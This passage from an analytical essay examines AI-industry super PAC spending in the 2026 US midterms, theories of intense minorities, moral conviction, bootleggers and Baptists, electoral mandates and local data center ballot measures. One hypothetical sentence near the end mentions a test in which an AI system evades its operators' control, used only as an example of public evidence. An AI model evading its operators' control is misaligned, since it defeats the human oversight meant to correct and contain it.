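Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, argued that the attacks had backfired. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, he said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Bores also said that the spending had raised AI as an issue. They may be right, but Bores also had at least $13 million in support during the same months, which would have made him better known even if nobody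 had attacked him. It is therefore unclear from the result how much the backlash helped him.

Lasher's victory does not prove that the threat failed, either. Bores led on the bill and drew $8 million in attacks, while Lasher only co-sponsored it and drew no comparable attacks. A cautious legislator might conclude that it is safe to vote for AI regulation but not to write it. That would be a success for Leading the Future, because even a bill that many legislators would co-sponsor cannot reach a vote unless someone writes it.

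A race in Utah that week was more encouraging for legislators who want to write AI bills. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, to drop an AI transparency bill. He refused, campaigned openly against AI super PAC money and won his race for the state senate.

### The general election

The networks spent much more cautiously in the fall. By late October, according to Sledge, only 5 percent of their direct spending in 2026 had gone to contested general election races. That is about $3 million of roughly $59 million, a small fraction of what they had spent on Bores alone. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

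Rick Claypool of Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much the public despised data centers and AI that might take people's jobs. That is plausible and consistent with the decision to stay out of close races. But Fairshake also spreads money across safe seats, so some of this caution may have been planned from the start.

Among competitive races, the industry's side spent the most in South Carolina, where it backed Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline." Stan reports that $4.8 million was spent for Graham, while White, writing a day earlier, reports nearly $4.1 million. White's figure includes spending on Graham's primary runoff, so not all of this money was for the general election.

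Public First's candidates had mixed results. In Colorado, the network spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman, who lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. In Alabama, it spent $960,000 in the primary to support Rhett Marques, a Republican, who then lost in a district that the state had redrawn in his party's favor. In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary, and she also lost.

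Most of the Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts," but party explains these results better than AI does. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, so a super PAC that backed Republicans in close races was likely to lose whatever its position on AI. Chow also credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key races. If that is right, AI contributed to the Republican defeats, but mainly through an issue that neither network had made central to its advertising.

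In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If the aim was to choose who sits in Congress, the election results about a month later supported him. But the threat of spending can also deter legislators from writing bills, and election results don't show that effect. In July, Congress was still stalled on AI legislation. Rogelberg points out that this suits Leading the Future, though Congress is slow about most things and the super PACs may have had little to do with the delay.

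Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million. In the earlier example, that amount was enough to keep as many as 24 House members compliant.

### Money as a measure of intensity

The biggest donors to these groups are certainly a minority, and they might seem to be the purest case of an intense one because they want something badly and outspend everyone else. If Leading the Future raised about $86 million, four people gave almost nine tenths of it. Public First has more donors, including employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but its largest gifts came from a single company, and most of its election money came from an unknown number of people.

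Whether the size of a gift shows intensity is another matter. A donation D is the product of the donor's wealth W and the share s of that wealth he is willing to give up:

D = s × W.

Someone with $2 billion who gives $25 million to a super PAC has given 1.25 percent of his fortune. A nurse with $40,000 in savings who gives the same share donates $500, and the billionaire's gift is 50,000 times as large. Her $500 is still the greater sacrifice, because she may have to put off repairing her car, while the billionaire does not have to go without anything. If she gave $2,000, or 5 percent, she would sacrifice even more, but the super PAC could still buy 12,500 times as many advertisements with the billionaire's money.

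Quadratic voting would treat the two donors very differently. If a credit cost one dollar, $25 million would buy

√25,000,000 = 5,000 votes,

while 25 million people giving a dollar each would get 25 million votes. A super PAC can buy the same advertisements with either sum. Its donors face no rising price and no fixed budget, so nothing makes them choose between AI and the other things they care about, and a rich donor can pay for campaigns on ten issues at once.

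Donations also don't show why people gave. A venture capitalist may believe that AI will cure diseases, expect to profit from weak rules, or both. A company's donation is even harder to interpret, because a company has no feelings of its own and its executives are spending other people's money.

The term "intense minority" fits the gun owners in Bouton and colleagues' study of the Senate better than it fits the donors to Leading the Future. Many ordinary people had decided to base their votes on one issue, so a senator who gave way to them was giving way to voters. A senator who gives way to Leading the Future is responding to how its advertisements might affect voters who may not care about AI policy at all. "Concentrated wealth" describes the donors' power more accurately, although some of them may also care intensely.

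### Whether rival networks balance each other

Madison hoped that rival factions would keep one another in check, and Public First looks like a good example. Leading the Future raised money to weaken regulation, and within months other wealthy donors funded Public First to oppose it. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher who gave $500,000 to the Public First network, told Transformer that he wanted to "counteract as much of that as I can."

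A rival super PAC can counteract the threat of attacks even if it never wins a race. In the example of the 100 House members, an attack took 3 points from its target, so at least 25 of them had to vote for the bill together. If a rival promises to defend anyone who is attacked, and its advertisements undo half of the damage, 13 are enough. A legislator who wants to write a bill like the RAISE Act knows that Leading the Future may spend $8 million against her, but also that a group such as Public First may spend more than that to help her.

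But the balance is fragile. Kovacevich said in June that New York's 12th was the only race in the country so far where the two sides had really fought each other, and he doubted there would soon be another like it. The race also left Public First's three super PACs with little money. At the end of June, according to Axios, they had about $2.1 million between them, while Leading the Future had $31.5 million, 15 times as much. The nonprofit may have had more in reserve, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill could not have known how much.

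A deeper objection is that both networks draw on AI fortunes. Campaign Legal Center puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's backers in the same small group of megadonors and calls the very rich a "faction" that drowns out the concerns of most Americans. White told NPR that the political fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." Even if the two companies have equal influence, the other people AI affects may not be fairly represented.

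This objection can go too far. The two sides disagree about something important, since one wants to override state laws that the other wants to keep. It would be odd to bar people who work in AI and think it dangerous from spending their money to say so. Their position is also much closer to public opinion. Most Americans want mandatory safety standards, and Public First is the network that supports something like them.

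The competition between the two networks still leaves out many views about AI. Public First's program includes transparency and safeguards but not a pause or a ban on superintelligence, so PauseAI's supporters have no large political fund on their side. People who oppose data centers near their homes don't have one either, though they seem to have done well without it in November's ballot measures. The two networks also sometimes agree on candidates, and both spent money to support Kevin Hern, an Oklahoma Republican.

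Campaign Legal Center would rather change the rules than rely on rival donors. It wants fuller disclosure, stricter enforcement of the ban on coordinating with candidates and, eventually, an end to unlimited election spending. The disclosure rules would force Public First to name its donors and Leading the Future to show whom it pays. Spending limits would do more to equalize influence, but they would also have stopped Public First from countering Leading the Future in New York. That would have been a loss only if Leading the Future had still been able to spend there.

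## Intensity that comes from belief and intensity that comes from interest

A venture capitalist who funds a super PAC and a retired teacher who marches against superintelligence may both feel strongly, but many people would respect the teacher's feeling more because she doesn't stand to profit. The Scottish philosopher David Hume was more forgiving of interest than of principle. In *Of Parties in General* (1741), he divided factions with a real difference between them into factions of interest, principle and affection. He called factions of interest, such as nobles against commoners, "the most reasonable, and the most excusable", because people are selfish and shouldn't be expected to be otherwise. Factions of affection follow a family or a leader whom most members have never met. He thought factions of principle, especially abstract principle, were perhaps the strangest thing in human affairs.

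Hume was thinking mainly of religion. He wrote that two men traveling in opposite directions can pass each other on a broad road, but two men with opposite religious principles collide even though neither needs to stop the other. He found quarrels over political principles easier to explain, because they lead to incompatible actions. If one man believes the crown belongs to a certain family and his neighbor believes it belongs to another, they cannot both get their way. The dispute over superintelligence also involves incompatible actions. A campaigner who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone cannot let developers build it, because she expects it to kill her too.

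Madison distinguished passion from interest when he defined faction. Belief-driven intensity is strong feeling that rests on a view of what is true or right, and interest-driven intensity is strong feeling that rests on what a person or firm stands to gain or lose. Hume thought one movement could contain both, and his examples suggest that leaders can be less sincere than their followers. In religious conflicts, he thought, the people acted from principle and the priests who stirred them up acted from interest. In a companion essay on British parties, he wrote that leaders of the Court and Country parties cared mostly about interest, while ordinary members cared mostly about principle.

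### Who pays and who benefits

In the early 1970s, the American political scientist James Q. Wilson proposed that the politics of a policy depends on whether its costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. Gustavsson's *Types of Policy and Types of Politics* (1980) explains the scheme and compares it with a rival. The table applies the labels from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* to examples from AI policy.

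| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A few bear the costs** | Interest-group politics: AI companies must pay illustrators for training on their work | Entrepreneurial politics: a handful of developers must pass safety tests |
| **Many bear the costs** | Client politics: taxpayers subsidize one company's data center | Majoritarian politics: a long pause protects everyone and delays everyone's medicines |

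Safety rules for the leading developers fit best under entrepreneurial politics. The companies know what the rules will cost them, while each member of the public gets a small and uncertain reduction in risk. Olson's theory suggests that such rules should usually fail. Melnick, a political scientist at Boston College, describes clean air as the classic case. But Wilson pointed out that Congress passed car safety laws in the 1960s over the objections of well-organized businesses.

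According to Gustavsson, Wilson thought that laws of this type gather support by attacking an evil, preferably an identifiable opponent such as a corporation. Their sponsors have little reason to compromise, because doing so would weaken the bill's "moralistic appeal". Moral feeling thus partly serves the purpose that money serves for a concentrated interest. The Sanders bill, with its prison terms and its sponsor's attacks on technology magnates, fits this description well.

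Other AI restrictions belong elsewhere in the table. A ban that withdrew products from hundreds of millions of users would be majoritarian, because it would spread its costs widely. A license that only rich companies could afford would be client politics if it protected them from competition at their customers' expense. Much of the argument about who is behind AI regulation is about which of these descriptions is accurate.

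The answer also depends on whether costs are measured against existing policy or against no policy at all, a question Gustavsson criticizes Wilson for leaving unsettled. Compared with having no AI laws, a state's safety law imposes costs on a few companies. Once that law exists, a federal act overriding it gives those companies a concentrated benefit, and the public bears whatever risk returns. Leading the Future and its opponents can therefore disagree about whether it is resisting a burden or asking for a favor, depending on which baseline they use.

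### The case for and against giving belief more weight

The teacher's best argument for giving her view extra weight is that she wants only benefits that everyone else would share. If she is right about superintelligence, a restriction would also save the engineers and investors who opposed it. Sincere believers may also be the only people who will warn of a danger that threatens everyone slightly, since nobody makes money from doing so.

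However, she can be wrong at almost no expense to herself. Suppose that a mistaken restriction would cost each person $1,000, and that her campaigning has one chance in 10 million of deciding whether it passes. Her error then costs her an expected

$1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = $0.0001,

or a hundredth of a cent. An investor who is wrong about an AI company can lose his savings, so he has a strong reason to check his facts.

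But he only has to check whether the company will make money, and he may be right about that without asking what its products will do to other people. Investors also could not learn from their losses in a catastrophe that killed them. Interest makes people careful about their own gains and losses, but someone with no stake in a company may be the first to notice a danger it poses to others.

### Research on moral conviction

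Some also say that belief makes people stubborn, and psychologists have tested this. They ask people how far their feelings about an issue are connected to their core moral beliefs or convictions, usually on a five-point scale. Respondents decide for themselves whether an issue is moral, so abortion can count as a matter of right and wrong for one person and a practical question for another.

*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews this research. One analysis combined 21 data sets, covering 40 issues and 39,085 cases, and found that people with stronger moral convictions were more likely to vote or take part in activism. The effect was equally strong on the left and the right. Three other studies examined why, using a strike by graduate assistants, a campaign for a faculty union and a proposed graduation test. In all three, a sense of obligation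 helped explain the link between conviction and people's plans to act, while the belief that acting would make a difference did not. This may be how some causes overcome the free-rider problem, because people who feel obliged to march don't base the decision on whether one more marcher will matter.

The same sense of certainty can make people indifferent to procedure. In an experiment that Skitka and colleagues describe, participants learned that a criminal defendant had been either executed after a fair trial or killed by a vigilante before any trial. Those convinced of his guilt thought his death equally fair in both cases, and those convinced of his innocence thought it equally unfair. Only participants unsure of his guilt cared whether he had been tried. In another experiment, people who had just read about a court decision that violated their moral convictions were more likely to steal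 the researchers' pen.

People with strong moral convictions are also less likely to go along with a majority. That can be admirable, but it is awkward for a movement that claims a democratic mandate. A campaigner who considers a ban a moral necessity may cite polls that support her, but she would probably not stop if the polls turned against her. Skitka, in *The Social and Political Implications of Moral Conviction*, calls the findings both "reassuring" and "terrifying", since moral conviction can protect people from obeying malevolent authorities but can also motivate political violence. Conviction need not lead to violence; PauseAI's members presumably have strong convictions, and the group forbids them to break the law.

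In *No Compromise* (2017), the political scientist Timothy Ryan reports that people with moralized attitudes oppose compromises, punish politicians who make them and give up material gains. In one study, 214 students and 413 online workers gave their views on five issues, including Social Security and same-sex marriage, and later rated a compromise on each. Ryan scaled all the answers from 0 to 1 and controlled for how extreme each person's view was and how important it was to them.

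| Difference in approval of a compromise between the top and bottom of each scale | Students | Online workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moral conviction | −0.145 | −0.123 |
| How much the issue affects the person directly | −0.004 | +0.009 |

Moral conviction made people less willing to compromise by 12 to 15 percent of the scale, a moderate effect. Having a personal stake made no detectable difference.

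In 2013 he also surveyed 1,345 Americans about Social Security. They could receive up to $4, but only if $5 went to a group that disagreed with them. They could also take smaller sums or refuse the money. 65 percent took nothing when the group was the conservative Tea Party Patriots, and 44 percent took nothing when it was a progressive organization. People with stronger moral convictions were more likely to refuse, though the statistical evidence was borderline.

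These questions did not concern AI, but they suggest that an illustrator who wants royalties may be easier to bargain with than a campaigner who thinks building superintelligence is wrong, or a developer who thinks delaying it is wrong. Refusing to compromise isn't always a fault, though, since the campaigner may be right that anything less than a ban would fail.

Kovacheff, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *The Problem with Morality*, give the rejection of science and technology as one of their two main examples of how moral conviction impairs progress. AI developers might cite this against their critics. It is a reason to examine moral objections carefully, but it can't show that a particular technology is safe. Political Science Now's *Varieties of Values* describes an American survey and experiment in which the most moralized values were also the most polarizing. This is a more practical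 worry for campaigners, because majorities in both parties want AI to slow down, and a campaign framed in highly moral terms could put that agreement at risk.

### Dworkin and Goodin on which preferences should count

Some philosophers think officials should ignore certain preferences, however strongly people hold them. In The New York Review of Books in February 1976, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, which are about one's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, from external preferences, which are about what other people should get. He wanted to explain why white Texans' support for segregation could not justify keeping a Black applicant out of a state law school, even if doing so would have satisfied more preferences overall.

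Dworkin's simplest example is a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a theater. Some residents want to swim and others want to see plays. Others never swim but prefer the pool because they admire athletes or think the theater is immoral. If officials count these external preferences, he argued, each swimmer benefits from someone else's preference as well as his own. The theatergoers may then lose because their neighbors think less of them, in which case the town has not treated them as equals.

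Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, reports the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's objection that leaving out external preferences would undercount the people who hold them. Chang keeps Dworkin's distinction but thinks Dworkin applied it too broadly. Chang argues that if environmentalists get satisfaction from recycling because of their moral beliefs, officials following Dworkin's approach would ignore that satisfaction.

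The political theorist Robert Goodin called the general procedure laundering preferences. As Chang explains, Goodin proposed "input filters" that exclude certain kinds of desires when officials add up what people want. He thought the logic of making social decisions by adding up preferences could justify the filters. The economist John Harsanyi, for example, would exclude sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill toward everyone, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anybody to help him hurt another.

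A woman who fears that superintelligence will kill everyone wants to stay alive, which is a personal preference, and wants strangers to stay alive, which is an external one. Under Dworkin's rule, officials would count her wish to live but not her wish for strangers to live, because the strangers' own wishes already count.

This prevents a real error. Suppose that a restriction would bring 100 voters 3 units of well-being each, for a total of 300. If 20 campaigners each report everyone's gain as their own, the reported total is

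20 × 300 + 80 × 3 = 6,240,

which is more than 20 times too high. Leaving out their external preferences brings the total back to 300. The campaigners have no cause for complaint, since their own lives and everyone else's are still in the sum.

Other cases are harder. A father may fear extinction mainly because of his small daughter, and it seems artificial to separate his concern for her from his concern for his own life. Dworkin admitted that personal and external preferences are sometimes too entangled for any practical test to separate. People not yet born raise another problem, because they have no preferences for officials to count. Leaving out other people's concern for them would remove them from the calculation entirely.

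Dworkin left room for such concerns. Replying to letters in The New York Review of Books that July, he wrote that external preferences are not bad in themselves and that nobody could be a liberal without some. In his view, an official may appeal directly to a moral principle, such as a duty to later generations, but may not act on it because it is popular. Programs of social justice, he wrote, "must stand or fall on their own merits". By this standard, a campaigner for future people needs a good argument, and feeling strongly doesn't make her argument any better.

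Dworkin's rule does not favor virtuous preferences, either. It counts an investor's wish for profit but excludes his hope that AI will cure strangers. A rule that excluded only malicious preferences would count both, along with the campaigner's fear, but it might exclude the satisfaction of someone who supports a ban mainly to see billionaires humiliated.

Neither approach deals with mistaken beliefs. The woman who fears extinction differs from her neighbors mainly in how likely she thinks it is. Her reasons for worrying may be evidence about that probability. But if an official has already used those reasons to estimate the probability, giving her extra weight because she is so frightened counts her belief twice.

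Officials can use people's beliefs as evidence about what will happen and their interests to work out who would gain or lose, so they don't have to rank one above the other. If a restriction would end an engineer's career, that loss counts against it whether or not he has thought about human extinction.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the name "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who act from interest and people who act from belief. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers wanted the same laws because their legal competitors had to close that day. The two groups could help each other without meeting, because the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the laws and the bootleggers had the money to help those politicians.

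A more recent example is Congress's 1977 amendment of the Clean Air Act, which led regulators to require new coal-fired power plants to clean their exhaust gases even if they burned low-sulfur coal. Environmentalists supported the requirement because they wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulfur coal, mostly in the East, supported it because they wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner coal from the West. Their alliance made the law more expensive than it had to be. But sulfur pollution was harmful, so the coal producers' motives were a reason to look hard at the law's design, not to doubt the danger.

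Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who later helped fund Leading the Future, applied Yandle's idea to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. The bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation protected a few approved companies from start-ups and open-source software. Andreessen also suggested that some apparent Baptists are bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to spread alarm. He warned that the bootleggers usually get what they want.

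His worry about competition is reasonable. A $20 million license is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 40 percent for a start-up that brings in $50 million. The large company might welcome the rule even if it did nothing for safety.

But the argument fits some restrictions much better than others. A ban on superintelligence would stop the biggest companies from building the product they are racing to develop, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to protect them. A pause that applies only above a high computing threshold, like the one in the Sanders bill, would mainly affect large developers. His objection applies better to the federal charter in the same bill, because established companies can more easily afford the lawyers.

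The companies' political spending is also mixed evidence. Anthropic has paid for advocacy of transparency rules, as Andreessen might have predicted of a leading developer. But OpenAI's president joined Andreessen in funding a network that wants to override state AI laws. An important part of the industry is therefore opposing state regulation, which counts against the claim that large AI companies want regulation in order to hold back small ones.

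Opponents of regulation also include Baptists, such as programmers who believe that everyone should be free to study and modify powerful software, and bootleggers, such as investors in AI companies, who profit from weaker rules. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, so his argument about paid advocates applies to him at least as much as to a researcher on a nonprofit salary. Having a financial interest does not make either of them wrong about AI.

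### Mixed motives on every side

Jaan Tallinn, one of the main donors to AI safety groups, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz invested too. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and some of that money, along with gifts from other employees, will probably go to AI safety groups. Their concern about AI may be completely sincere, and many of them held it before the company existed.

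The interest can still affect which groups grow. Donors who work at Anthropic may honestly think that testing models is more useful than campaigning to stop their development, and give accordingly. A group that wants Anthropic to shut down its most advanced research would then get little, although nobody had tried to silence it. Other groups might notice and soften their demands. Disclosing each gift would make this easier to see but would not fund the critics.

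On the other side, some investors make moral arguments. In a manifesto published in October 2023, Andreessen wrote that slowing AI would cost lives, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. He also stands to earn a great deal if AI develops quickly. He may sincerely believe what he wrote, and his financial interest may make it easier to believe.

Workers who fear being replaced by AI have an obvious interest in the matter, but many of them also have moral views about it. An illustrator may want to protect her income and also think it wrong for a company to train a model on her drawings without asking. A truck driver may want to keep his job and also think that a town needs decent work. Losing a job is a real harm, and people who may lose theirs are entitled to object, though opponents sometimes dismiss them as protecting their own jobs.

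Neighbors of data centers may be the most straightforward case. They want to avoid noise and higher electricity bills, and some also believe that residents should decide what companies build in their town. They know more about the noise than anyone in Congress. A neighbor who also believes the data center could lead to human extinction may be right, but living next door gives him no special knowledge about that risk.

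### Whether anyone can observe a motive, and whether it matters

Nobody can directly observe whether a person acts from belief or interest, and people do not always know their own motives. But outsiders can learn something from what people do when belief and interest conflict.

Suppose an employee of an AI company owns $5 million of its shares. She expects a pause on advanced AI to halve their value and a licensing rule to raise it by 10 percent. The pause would cost her $2.5 million, so if she publicly supports it, she probably means it. If she supports only the licensing rule, which would earn her $500,000, her motive is unclear.

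It also helps to know whether someone's view came before their stake in the issue, and whether it changed when the stake did. A researcher who warned about AI as a student and kept warning about it after joining a developer is more convincing than a lobbyist who changed his mind when he changed clients. This evidence is imperfect. A person may give up money for status, or take a job at a company because he already agreed with it.

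These clues matter when an official has to rely on someone's word. A senator might think there is a 20 percent chance that unpublished tests have found a serious danger, and three witnesses could testify that the tests did find one.

| Witness | Chance of this testimony if the danger is real | Chance of it if not | Senator's new estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive whose company would gain from a new rule | 95% | 85% | 22% |
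| Independent researcher | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Employee who would lose money under the rule | 30% | 3% | 71% |

These percentages are invented too. The executive's testimony, like letters from an activist group's mailing list, would probably have come whether or not the danger was real, so it barely changes the senator's estimate. But it does not make the danger less likely, so an official would be wrong to worry less just because a self-interested company has warned her.

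People's motives don't affect the legitimacy of their political participation. A citizen who votes for a candidate because he wants lower taxes has the same vote, and the same right to petition Congress, as someone who wants to save humanity. If officials gave more weight to pure motives, they would have to decide whose motives were pure, and they would usually choose their allies'. A law is also no less binding because some of its supporters profit from it. Sunday closing laws applied to everyone, even people who knew that bootleggers profited from them.

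Public officials are an exception, because they exercise power on other people's behalf. A regulator who owns shares in a company she licenses has a conflict of interest even if she believes in every decision she makes. She should sell the shares or leave decisions about the company to someone else. Lobbyists and activists do not hold that kind of power, so it is usually enough for them to disclose who pays them.

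Motive also matters less as evidence becomes public. If an outside laboratory can repeat a test in which an AI system evades its operators' control, a senator no longer needs to know whether the people who first reported the result owned shares, feared for their jobs or had joined a protest movement.

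## What elections and ballot measures authorize

Elections and referendums can give campaigners the authority to carry out a policy, while rallies, petitions and polls cannot. A vote to ban data centers counts the same whether the voter dislikes the noise or fears superintelligence, and the ban, if passed, binds even people who reject both reasons. However, it is difficult to work out which policy the voters chose.

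### What a mandate requires

To claim a mandate for a policy, a politician needs to show that voters knew what they were being offered, that a majority voted for it or for candidates who promised it, and that they did so because of the policy. The last condition is usually the hardest to show. In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), Dahl accepted that winning gives a president the constitutional authority to govern, but argued that it doesn't show voters wanted the president's policies, because election returns record only which candidate people chose. Finding out why they chose him requires asking them, which nobody could do reliably before scientific polling began in the 1930s. By then, presidents had been claiming mandates for a century, starting with Andrew Jackson. Polls often undermine these claims. Ronald Reagan's supporters saw a mandate for conservative policies in his 1980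 victory, with about 51 percent of the popular vote, but many of his voters mainly wanted Jimmy Carter out of office.

*Mandate Politics* (2006), by the political scientists Lawrence Grossback, David Peterson and James Stimson, treats a mandate as an interpretation of an election that politicians and journalists share for a time. It identifies three American elections that produced one, in 1964, 1980 and 1994. After each, many members of Congress shifted their votes in the direction the election seemed to favor, then gradually returned to their usual patterns over the following months. The shift lasted long enough for Congress to pass major laws. A mandate in this sense can influence politicians even if they have misread the voters.

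### Ostrogorski's paradox

Around 1900, the Russian political scientist Moisei Ostrogorski complained that permanent parties make people vote on many unrelated issues at once. Later scholars named a paradox after him. Suppose five voters each give three issues equal weight and vote for the party they agree with on at least two. The Blue Party wants to restrict AI and the Red Party does not.

| Voter | Agrees on AI with | Agrees on health care with | Agrees on taxes with | Votes for |
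| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Blue | Blue | Red | Blue |
| Ben | Blue | Red | Blue | Blue |
| Cal | Red | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| Dee | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Eve | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| **Majority** | Red, 3 to 2 | Red, 3 to 2 | Red, 3 to 2 | Blue, 3 to 2 |

Blue wins the election, although a majority rejects its position on each issue. If its leaders then restricted AI and cited their victory as a mandate, three of the five voters would object, including Cal, who voted for Blue.

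The gap can be larger in a bigger electorate. A party can win with just over half of the voters, each of whom agrees with it on just over half of the issues, while everyone else disagrees with it about everything. Its average support on an issue is then only a little more than

½ × ½ = ¼.

Real voters also don't weigh issues equally. If everybody in a district chose between the candidates because of grocery prices, the winner's position on AI could have the support of 5 percent of voters or 95 percent, and the result would be the same. The paradox shows that nobody can work out the support for one policy from the party's share of the vote, especially when few people voted because of that policy. It doesn't show that winning parties usually lack support for their policies.

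### The midterms of November 2026

Some Democrats who won in November had campaigned on a specific data center policy. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia included hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium lasting until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

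Hinojosa can fairly say that Texans knew about her plan for a moratorium when they elected her. But the governor she defeated, Greg Abbott, had told the state's environmental regulator on September 21 to halt data center permits. Since both candidates favored some kind of halt, voters couldn't decide whether to have one by choosing between them. Hinojosa's victory is therefore weaker evidence of support for her moratorium than it would have been if Abbott had promised to keep building.

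The new Democratic majorities in Congress have a weaker claim to a mandate on AI, because voters had plenty of other reasons to support them. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) lists high prices, the Iran war and the usual midterm losses of the president's party, and then argues that few people had expected a victory on this scale. Opposition to President Trump was another reason. In July, 42 percent of registered voters told the Pew Research Center that they considered their vote a vote against him, and 22 percent considered it a vote for him (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*).

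Polls suggest that data centers mattered to many people without deciding many votes. Stanciuc reports that in NBC News' exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Just before the election, only 3 percent named AI data centers as the country's most important issue in an NBC poll, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Both questions combined AI with data centers, so the answers don't distinguish worry about superintelligence from worry about a substation.

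CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed having a data center in their community backed Democrats, and concludes that the opposition benefited Democratic candidates. But most Republicans also opposed local data centers and still voted Republican. The pattern could have appeared even if data centers changed no votes. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) cites an August survey of 1,000 adults by University of Massachusetts researchers, in which 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed data centers in their communities. If 52 of every 100 voters were Democrats, 48 were Republicans, and all of them voted for their own party out of habit, the opponents would include about 40 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so about 61 percent of opponents would vote Democratic.

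Newsweek had scored every member of Congress from "AI Skeptic" to "AI Booster". Its *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the time of publication were boosters. This is striking only if boosters were less common among the Republicans who won. If 85 percent of all House Republicans were boosters, 15 picked at random would include about 13.

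However, Reason cites an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. The message may have failed, or candidates in difficult races may have been more willing to try it. Reason attributes the result to Republicans also turning against data centers, which made it hard for Democrats to stand out. A better study would compare how much the vote had shifted since the last election in similar precincts with and without a proposed data center. No such study seems to have appeared yet.

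### Which party voters trust on AI

Daniller and colleagues also report that 51 percent of American adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. On economic policy, 37 percent agreed with the Democrats and 36 percent with the Republicans, so at most 27 percent agreed with neither. The AI figure therefore reflects something specific to AI as well as general disgust with politics.

It also limits what the Democrats can claim. Even if everyone else in the survey had agreed with them on AI, their support would have been 49 percent. Opinions may have changed between July and November, and voters differ from nonvoters, but September polls still showed the parties almost level on AI.

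Voters see a difference between the parties on data centers. In an exit poll published by the advocacy group Climate Power, Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). The group has an interest in that result, but the result fits what lawmakers had been doing. On Newsweek's scale, where 1 is the most skeptical and 5 the most enthusiastic, Republicans in Congress averaged 3.64 on data centers and Democrats 1.97. The two parties' averages were close on AI safety and on regulation.

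Party labels were thus of some use to voters who wanted fewer data centers, but mostly not to voters who wanted Congress to stop the development of superintelligence, because they could infer almost nothing about a candidate's view on that from the candidate's party.

### The 41 local measures

Referendums separate one issue from the rest, as Ostrogorski wanted. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures related to data centers, including 21 in Ohio and seven in Illinois. They favored limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The table combines figures from that article and *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026).

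| Measure | Number | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full ban on data centers | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, often by size | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium (Maine) | 3 | Approved |
| Other limits and statements of opposition | 7 | Approved |
| Permission or support for data centers | 13 | Rejected |
| Extra review of industrial projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | 1 | Rejected |

Bonatesta counts three full bans in Ohio, but *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists five Ohio communities that approved them: Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua. Four others, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, which would allow a small server building but not the enormous centers that AI companies want.

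Other measures regulated data centers without banning them. In Grove City, Ohio, residents must now approve any development that covers more than 50 acres, needs at least 20 megawatts or consumes 500,000 gallons of water a day. In Perry, Ohio, developers who want tax incentives for certain very large data centers must give the community financial guarantees.

A few of the year's measures did not directly concern data centers. Talking Points Memo notes that one of the Kansas measures banned a type of battery storage system. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted by 2,710 to 1,371 to require voter approval of large tax districts, which cities use to finance many kinds of development. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes a measure in Janesville, Wisconsin, that requires voter approval of any project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors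 site. Residents may have voted for the Wisconsin measures mainly because of data centers, but they also gained a veto over a stadium or a factory.

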